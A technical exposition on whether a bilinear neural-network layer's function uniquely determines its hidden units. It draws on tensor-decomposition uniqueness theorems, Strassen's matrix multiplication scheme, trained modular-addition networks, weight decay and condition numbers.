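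*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the units of trained networks directly. The networks use the same weights for both numbers, add the two results and apply a ReLU. With n = 23 and 512 units, each unit had a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. Within each frequency, the phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the ReLU was replaced with a square after training. This change made the network a squaring layer with 23 inputs, whose function cannot determine its units at widths above 276.

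They also derived the outputs for squaring units. Suppose all frequencies have equally many units of equal strength, and the phases within each frequency cancel when doubled and when quadrupled. Then, up to a common factor, output c is −1, plus n/2 if c is the correct answer, plus n/4 if c is 2a mod n, and plus n/4 if c is 2b mod n. Again, the formula contains no phases. Three phases 60° apart satisfy the cancellation condition, whatever the first phase is.

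The extra peaks at 2a and 2b also show that a network can reach perfect accuracy without computing the exact addition table, because it only has to give the correct answer the largest output.

### A bilinear layer with one concatenated input

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer with 64 hidden units on addition modulo 113. They joined the one-hot vectors for the two numbers into one shared input with 226 entries. They trained the layer on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 100,000 steps with weight decay. The layer showed delayed generalisation, known as grokking. It quickly fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at chance for a time before jumping to 100%.

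Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues' similarity measure divided training into three periods: the initial state, memorisation and the final solution. The function kept changing after the jump in accuracy, and the frequencies in the weights stabilised only near the end of training. The researchers compared functions and frequencies but did not examine whether the individual units could have been different.

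The trained layer cannot have computed the exact addition table. Its outputs are all linear combinations of 64 products and a constant, so at most 65 of them can be linearly independent, while the table has 113 independent outputs. However, three units at a single frequency would be enough for perfect accuracy. Because n is prime, cos(θ(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer, so that answer always ranks first. The next-best answer scores about 0.9985, so the margin is tiny, but using several frequencies widens it.

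The function of a generic layer with 226 inputs, 113 outputs and 64 units determines its units, because the layer has more outputs than units and the number of units is far below the limit from the trisecant lemma. But if training produces an exact sum of cosines, with three or more units for some frequency, we can rotate the phases of that frequency's units as before, so infinitely many sets of units compute the same function. If the sum is only approximate, the function may determine the units, but rotating the phases still barely changes the function.

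The layer has further freedom if only its values on valid inputs matter. A quadratic function of 226 variables has 25,651 coefficients, but there are only 12,769 valid inputs. For each output, the quadratic functions that are zero on all valid inputs form a space of dimension 12,882. Two layers can therefore give the same outputs for every pair of numbers and still have different function tensors.

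Some of this freedom exists at any width. The entries in each half of a valid input add up to 1, so we can add a constant to the 113 entries of w_h that read a and subtract it from the 113 that read b without changing w_h·x on any valid input. The same is true of v_h, so each unit has at least two free parameters. Changing them is harmless for interpretation, because the unit still computes the same product for every pair of numbers. Weight decay also removes this freedom by favouring equal averages in the two halves. Rotating the phases, however, changes the products themselves.

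*Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* tests bilinear networks on addition modulo 97 without examining their hidden units. It arranges each output's values for all pairs of numbers in a matrix, takes the two-dimensional Fourier transform and uses entropy to measure how widely the squared magnitudes spread over the frequencies. For exact addition, the entropy is log 97. The test can show whether a network uses the right frequencies, but it cannot distinguish between sets of hidden units that compute the same function.

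### How a symmetry moves the units

Modular addition has a symmetry: if a increases by 1, so does the answer. To see what a symmetry does to hidden units, suppose that invertible matrices G and H satisfy

f(Gx) = Hf(x)

for every input x. If we replace w_h and v_h by Gᵀw_h and Gᵀv_h, and p_h by H⁻¹p_h, the new layer computes H⁻¹f(Gx), which is f(x). The symmetry has turned one set of units for the function into another. If the units are identified, the two sets must be the same up to trivial changes, so every symmetry of the function can only permute the units.

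Increasing a by 1 turns the phase φ of a unit with frequency r by 2πr/n. Since n is an odd prime, the phase takes n different values before it returns to where it started, even if we count phases half a turn apart as the same. A permutation of three units cannot produce that many phases when n is greater than 3, so the real units are not identified. With complex weights, the same shift only multiplies x̂_r by a constant. This change is trivial, so the complex units can be unique.

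Shifting the numbers gives only finitely many alternatives. On arbitrary input vectors, the function also has continuous symmetries, because for each frequency pair separately we can rotate x̂_r and ŷ_r by any two angles and rotate the output by their sum. These rotations account for two of the four dimensions in each pair's family. The other two dimensions change the angles between the three units' phases and don't come from any symmetry of the task.

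### Multiplying 2 × 2 matrices

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices A and B takes eight products of entries. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven products of combinations of entries are enough. His scheme is a bilinear layer with two separate inputs of four entries each, four outputs and seven hidden units. With C = AB, its units are:

| Unit | Factor from A | Factor from B | Contribution to C |
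|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ + b₂₂ | + c₁₁, + c₂₂ |
| 2 | a₂₁ + a₂₂ | b₁₁ | + c₂₁, − c₂₂ |
| 3 | a₁₁ | b₁₂ − b₂₂ | + c₁₂, + c₂₂ |
| 4 | a₂₂ | b₂₁ − b₁₁ | + c₁₁, + c₂₁ |
| 5 | a₁₁ + a₁₂ | b₂₂ | − c₁₁, + c₁₂ |
| 6 | a₂₁ − a₁₁ | b₁₁ + b₁₂ | + c₂₂ |
| 7 | a₁₂ − a₂₂ | b₂₁ + b₂₂ | + c₁₁ |

For example, units 3 and 5 add up to a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is c₁₂.

Kruskal's condition fails because it requires the three k-ranks to sum to at least 16 for seven units, and each k-rank is at most 4. Other sets of seven units do give the same tensor. Seven units have 70 parameters and the tensor has 64 entries, which leaves a family of alternatives with at least six dimensions.

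Symmetry gives an even larger family. For any invertible matrices X, Y and Z,

(XAY)(Y⁻¹BZ) = X(AB)Z.

We can therefore apply Strassen's scheme to XAY and Y⁻¹BZ, then remove X and Z from the result. If X and Z are the identity and Y adds t times the first column of A to the second, then Y⁻¹ subtracts t times the second row of B from the first. Unit 3 computes a₁₁(b₁₂ − (1 + t)b₂₂), and unit 5 computes ((1 + t)a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂. Their sum is still c₁₂. Each value of t gives a different set of seven units for the same function.

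The matrices X, Y and Z together have 12 entries, and three of these parameters only rescale units, so the family has nine dimensions. In 1978 de Groote proved that the family contains every seven-product scheme in which each product multiplies a combination of entries of A by a combination of entries of B. Unlike in modular addition, the symmetries of the task produce all the alternatives, and complex weights do not remove them.

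A layer that receives A and B as one shared input has more possibilities. Seven units are still necessary, as Winograd proved, but a unit may now combine entries of both matrices in the same factor. Spiizer classifies the resulting schemes. Besides Strassen's, there is one new scheme, a group related to an older method by Waksman, and a one-parameter family, none of which the symmetries can turn into Strassen's. In the new scheme, for example,

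c₁₁ = (a₁₁ + b₂₂ − b₂₁)b₁₁ − (b₂₂ − b₂₁)(a₁₂ + b₁₁) + a₁₂b₂₂.

The first two products both contain the term (b₂₂ − b₂₁)b₁₁, which involves only B and cancels. Here the function tensor allows kinds of hidden units that the weight tensor of Strassen's scheme rules out. Sharing the input added nothing for complex multiplication.

For larger matrices, symmetry does not account for all the differences between schemes, even with separate inputs. Spiizer notes that computer searches have found more than 14,000 schemes for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 49 products, no two of which are related by symmetry.

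Elser's *A network that learns Strassen multiplication* (2016) describes a neural network that learned a seven-product scheme through a training procedure called conservative learning. The network's weights could be any real numbers, so training could end anywhere in the nine-dimensional family. Most members of the family are of little practical use, because multiplying by their coefficients takes more computation than the scheme saves.

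Tschannen and colleagues dealt with this problem in *StrassenNets* (2017) by restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1. They trained a network with seven products on 100,000 pairs of random matrices, first with ordinary weights and then with restricted ones. They needed about 25 random starts to find an exact solution. By de Groote's theorem, that solution must be Strassen's scheme in other coordinates. The restriction leaves only finitely many members of the family, but it comes from the training method, not from the function, which all of them share.

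## Trained layers with redundant or nearly redundant units

A layer may have more hidden units than are needed to compute its function. This almost never happens with random weights at widths where generic units are identified, but training may produce such a layer, because nothing forces a network to use every unit. The generic theorems do not apply to these layers.

### Spare units

A unit whose output vector is zero adds nothing to the function, so its w_h and v_h can be anything. Two units can also have the same w and v. Suppose a layer has to add x₁x₂ to output 1 and 2x₁x₂ to output 2. One unit with output vector p = (1, 2) is enough, but training may produce two units with the same w and v, one with p = (1, 0) and the other with p = (0, 2). Someone reading the weights would then find a separate unit for each output. Merging the two units by adding their output vectors leaves the function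 unchanged and frees a unit.

A free unit makes all the others ambiguous, because it allows us to split any of them:

p(w·x)(v·x) = p(w·x)((v − u)·x) + p(w·x)(u·x)

for any vector u. The units of a layer can therefore be identified only if its function needs all R of them.

For separate inputs, Lovitz and Petrov (2021) prove in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* that a function needs at least min(R, k_P + k_W + k_V − R − 1) units. If the k-ranks add up to 2R + 1, one less than Kruskal's theorem requires, the function still needs all R units, although other sets of R units may compute it. For a shared input, two simple lower bounds are the number of linearly independent outputs and, for any combination of the outputs, max(p, q), where p and q are the numbers of its positive and negative eigenvalues. Neither bound can exceed 512 for the TinyStories layer, so they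 cannot show that the layer needs all 2,048 of its units.

The function of a layer with spare units can still determine some of its hidden units. Lovitz and Petrov's splitting theorem limits how much the units can change when the inputs are separate. A set of rank-one terms splits if we can divide it into two nonempty parts whose spans share only the zero tensor. The theorem guarantees a split if the set has at most d_P + d_W + d_V − 2 terms, where d_P, d_W and d_V are the dimensions of the spans of its p, w and v vectors.

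To compare two layers with the same function, we put all their units in one set and give the second layer's units a minus sign, so the set adds up to zero. If the set splits, each part also adds up to zero, and we can continue until no part splits further. If a part has just one unit from each layer, the two layers share that unit.

Suppose the second layer has e more units than the first, and the k-ranks of the first layer's R units add up to at least 2R + 2 + e. By the splitting theorem, a part that contains s ≥ 2 of the first layer's units and does not split must contain at least 2s − 1 of the second layer's units, which uses up at least s − 1 of the e extra units. Each extra unit can therefore account for the loss of at most two original units, so at least R − 2e of the original units reappear in the second layer. For example, if a function comes from 700 generic units with d = m = 512,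 any layer with 710 units that computes it contains at least 680 of the original ones.

One extra unit really can replace two. Let the outputs be x₁y₁ and x₂y₂, and let A, B and C be the values of (x₁ + cx₂)(y₁ + cy₂) at c = 1, −1 and 2. Then

x₁y₁ = A + B/3 − C/3 and x₂y₂ = (2C − 3A + B)/6,

so three units compute both outputs, and none of them is one of the original two.

### Units that share an input vector

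A function may need every unit and still not determine them, because units with a common input vector can be mixed, as we saw for two units. If g units all have the same w, their joint contribution is

(w·x) Mx, where M = Σ p_h v_hᵀ.

Each factorisation of M gives another set of g units. If M has rank g, these sets form a family of dimension g(g − 1), or 90 for ten units. All of them share the projection w·x and the linear map M that it multiplies. We can therefore describe the group as a single gate on a linear map, while claims about its individual units depend on the choice of factors. When both projections take the same input, the shared vector may be w in one unit and v in another, since swapping the two doesn't change a unit's output.

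Chiantini and colleagues give a⊗a⊗a + b⊗b⊗a, whose two terms share a vector, as an example of a tensor that random sampling produces with probability zero. Training could produce such a tensor if several outputs depend on whether the same feature is present.

A shared vector need not affect the rest of the layer. Consider a layer with three linearly independent output vectors and the products

x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₄x₅.

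Any two different products of the form x₁(αx₂ + βx₃) can replace x₁x₂ and x₁x₃. But adding a multiple of x₄x₅ to such a product gives a result of rank four, which no single unit can compute. The third unit therefore appears in every three-unit layer with this function.

The earlier criterion for layers with linearly independent output vectors and products q₁, …, q_R also works for one unit at a time. Unit h is in every R-unit layer with the same function exactly when no product in the span of the q's, apart from multiples of q_h, has a nonzero coefficient on q_h. Any other basis of products must then include a multiple of q_h, and the outputs determine p_h. It is enough that the input vectors span at least s + 2 dimensions in every group of s ≥ 2 units that includes h, which is the earlier rank condition applied only to groups containing h.

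A large overlap between two layers does not prove that any particular unit is identified. For example, if one layer contains products a and b, another a and c, and a third b and c, then any two layers share a product, but no product is in all three.

For separate inputs, Lovitz and Petrov allow their uniqueness condition to fail for small groups of units. Suppose that the function needs all R units, and that in every group S of more than s units, the ranks of the p, w and v vectors add up to at least 2|S| + 2. Then the units of any other R-unit layer with the same function can be divided into groups of at most s, each making the same contribution as a group of the same size in the original layer. If the condition fails only for one pair of units, which have the same w, we can take s = 2. Every other pair meets the condition, so only that pair can change.

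One kind of vector can also be identified without the others. *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* (2015) points out that, even when two vectors in one factor matrix are parallel, every decomposition may contain that same matrix, up to the order and scaling of its columns. In a layer with separate inputs, this would fix all the directions w_h but not which v and p go with them. *Overview of Constrained PARAFAC Models* (2014) describes a condition that guarantees this when the parallel vectors are confined to one matrix.

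To get from the w vectors to complete units, the *Canonical polyadic decomposition of third-order tensors* paper uses the condition

max(min(k_P, k_V − 1), min(k_P − 1, k_V)) + k_W ≥ R + 1.

If two w vectors are parallel, k_W is 1 and the left side is at most R. The condition then fails, as it must.

### What weight decay does

Weight decay affects how a layer uses its spare units. Suppose training adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss as a penalty. Rescaling a unit's three vectors does not change the function if the product of their lengths stays fixed, so the penalty is smallest when the lengths are equal. If the product is τ, this minimum penalty is 3τ^(2/3). Splitting the unit into two identical units that each contribute half its output multiplies the minimum by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. Merging duplicates therefore lowers the penalty, but the units this frees are still spare.

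The penalty is also lower for some choices of units that share a w than for others. The factorisation of M with the lowest penalty is its singular value decomposition, in which the v vectors are mutually orthogonal, as are the p vectors. Training might reach these units reliably even though the function would not determine them.

Pearce and colleagues measured the effect of weight decay on the eigenvalues of their digit classifiers. They estimated the number of important eigenvalues by

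(Σ|λ_i|)² / Σλ_i².

If k eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero, this number is k. If the only nonzero eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, it is almost exactly 2. Stronger weight decay lowered the number, while more Gaussian noise on the input images raised it. Pearce and colleagues write in the main text that more noise gives a lower-rank spectrum, which conflicts with the measurements in their appendix. Noise also made the eigenvectors sparser, so that each used fewer pixels, while weight decay had little effect on them. Dropout had no noticeable effect.

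These measurements count eigenvalues, which are related to the number of hidden units needed. If each of the ten logits had only 20 positive and 20 negative eigenvalues, 20 units per logit would be enough, or 200 in total. A layer with 512 units would then have at least 312 more than it needs. Pearce and colleagues report that only a small fraction of the eigenvalues are large enough to matter, but the rest are not zero, so the exact function may still need every unit.

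Weight decay alone would not have made any units exactly zero. The digit classifiers trained on the 60,000 MNIST training images for 20 to 100 epochs in batches of 2,048, which is about 600 to 3,000 steps. At each step, the AdamW optimiser shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. The weight decay was 1.0, and the learning rate started at 0.001 and averaged half that under the cosine schedule. A weight that received no gradient would keep about 74% of its initial size after 20 epochs and 22% after 100. A unit whose three vectors all shrank this way would still contribute 41% of its initial amount after 20 epochs and 1% after 100. In the TinyStories model, where weight decay was only 0.1, such a unit would still contribute about 10% after about 15,000 steps.

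Counts of redundant units in layers with a nonlinear gate would apply only partly to bilinear layers. If several SwiGLU units have the same gate vector w, we can refactor their v and p vectors as in a bilinear layer. But if they share v and have different gate vectors, we generally cannot combine the gates into one, as we can in a bilinear layer. Conversely, a unit with a ReLU gate is inactive whenever w·x is negative, so it may never be active on the training data. A bilinear unit is zero on all the data only if w·x or v·x is zero for every input.

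### Different units with almost the same function

Even if a function determines its units, very different weights may give almost the same function. Take a layer with four inputs, two outputs and two units, and choose a large number t:

- unit 1 multiplies x₁ + x₃/t by x₂ + x₄/t and has the output vector (t, 1);
- unit 2 multiplies x₁ by x₂ and has the output vector (−t, 0).

The large contributions to the first output almost cancel, and the layer computes

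f₁ = x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄/t,
f₂ = x₁x₂ + (x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)/t + x₃x₄/t².

The four input vectors are linearly independent and the output vectors are not parallel, so by the double-eigenvalue argument the function determines both units. But increasing t from 1,000 to 2,000 changes the outputs by at most about 0.001 for inputs between −1 and 1, while the weight from unit 2 to the first output goes from −1,000 to −2,000.

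As t grows, the outputs approach x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₂. No two-unit layer computes these exactly, since every combination that includes the first output has rank four. Two units can only approximate them more and more closely, with weights that grow without limit. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*, prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, if sums of R terms approach a tensor that R terms cannot produce exactly, at least two of the terms grow without bound.

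The condition number of a decomposition measures how sensitive its terms are to small changes in their sum. It is the largest possible ratio between the change in the terms and the change in their sum, for very small changes that keep the number of terms the same. It equals 1 divided by the smallest singular value of a matrix whose columns are the vectors of an orthonormal basis for each term's tangent space. It is infinite exactly when the Jacobian test described earlier shows a dependence between tangent spaces.

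The formula also covers hidden units with a shared input, as long as w_h and v_h are not parallel. In the example with t, the condition number is at least about 0.8t², or 800,000 at t = 1,000. At that value, an error of one millionth in the function can change the units' contributions by 0.8.

### Robust uniqueness and average sensitivity

A theorem must exclude such cancellations to guarantee that similar functions have similar units. *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability* (Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) does this for ordinary rank-one terms, and so for layers with separate inputs. It replaces the k-rank with a robust version, the largest k such that every k columns of a matrix form a submatrix whose smallest singular value is at least 1/τ. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) have k-rank 2, but their robust k-rank is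 2 only if τ is at least about 1,414.

If the three robust k-ranks add up to at least 2R + 2, and another R-unit layer computes nearly the same function with weight vectors of bounded length, then its vectors are close to the original ones after reordering and rescaling. This result needs no k-rank assumption about the second layer, because the proof shows that its k-ranks must be large too. This also means that no layer with fewer units and bounded weights can come arbitrarily close to the function.

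Kruskal's original argument does not give a useful bound of this kind, because it works by induction on sets of vectors and each step multiplies the error by about τ times the dimension. With hundreds of steps, the two functions would have to agree to within an exponentially small error. Bhaskara and colleagues change the induction so that the errors do not build up, which makes the permitted error equal to the desired accuracy divided by a polynomial. But this polynomial includes the factor R⁶, which is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for 512 units. The theorem shows how the required precision grows with the size of a layer, but that precision is far too high for certifying a trained layer of 512 units.

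Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions*, studied how sensitive decompositions are on average when the vectors of their terms are random. They proved that the average condition number is infinite when one of the tensor's dimensions is 2, as in a layer with two outputs. They gave strong evidence that it is finite when all three dimensions are at least 3.

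If one instead draws the tensor itself at random from all tensors of a given rank, the average condition number is infinite for rank 2 and for most higher ranks, as Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019) proved in *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*. For separate inputs with d = m = 512, their result covers every width from 2 to about 86,300 units. A typical function can still have a finite condition number when the average is infinite. In the rank-2 case, they prove the result by finding a small set of tensors whose condition numbers are large enough to make the whole average infinite.

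Neither kind of random draw describes training. A newly initialised layer resembles the case with random vectors, but training then selects weights for the function they compute. Beltrán and colleagues warn that tests on randomly chosen vectors are biased towards well-conditioned problems, so such tests could also make the units of trained layers seem more stable than they are.

The directions of the vectors may be more stable than the sizes of the terms. For random tensors of rank 2, Beltrán and colleagues proved that the average condition number is finite if one ignores the terms' sizes, and their experiments suggest this holds for higher ranks. In the earlier example, raising t from 1,000 to 2,000 turns each vector by at most about 0.0005 radians but roughly doubles both units' contributions. A claim about which inputs a unit combines may therefore be reliable even if a claim about its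 strength is not.

### Inputs that cover only part of the space

So far we have compared functions on all possible inputs. If the inputs a layer receives all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, its outputs determine its function only on that subspace, where it acts as a layer with k inputs. Adding any vectors orthogonal to the subspace to w_h and v_h leaves these outputs unchanged. Whether the projections of w_h and v_h onto the subspace are identified depends on k rather than d.

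For the TinyStories layer, with 512 outputs and 2,048 units, the earlier parameter count and theorems give:

| Dimensions covered by the inputs (k) | Are the parts of the units inside the subspace identified for generic weights? |
|---|---|
| Up to 71 | No |
| 72 to 84 | The theorems leave this open |
| 85 to 512 | Yes |

If the inputs span at most 63 dimensions, there are at most 2,016 linearly independent quadratic forms on them, so the 2,048 products must be linearly dependent, whatever the weights are. We can then change the output vectors, without changing any w or v, and keep the layer's function on these inputs the same.

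Inputs that only nearly lie in a subspace still determine the whole function, but some coefficients have very little effect on the output. If the part of the input outside the subspace is about 1% as large as the part inside, a product of two outside components is about 1/10,000 as large as a product of two inside components. The coefficients of such products can therefore be badly wrong after training with hardly any increase in the loss.

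Pearce and colleagues trained a digit classifier without regularisation and found visible patterns in its eigenvectors at the edge of the image, where pixels are active in fewer than 1% of the samples. Adding such a pattern to the edge pixels alone caused many misclassifications. Another classifier could have quite different weights on those pixels and still agree with this one on almost all ordinary digits.

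Inputs that span the whole space can also fail to determine the function if they all satisfy a quadratic equation, as the valid inputs for modular addition do. Pearce and colleagues report that training makes use of quadratic regularities in the data. Their classifier for images of a 1 and its negative needed a constant threshold. When they trained it without biases, it relied instead on quadratic invariances of the training images, which did not generalise well.

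Adding Gaussian noise in every input direction removes the exact ambiguity, since a quadratic function that is zero on all the noisy inputs must be zero everywhere. But if the noise is weak, the outputs still give little information about the directions that only the noise reaches.
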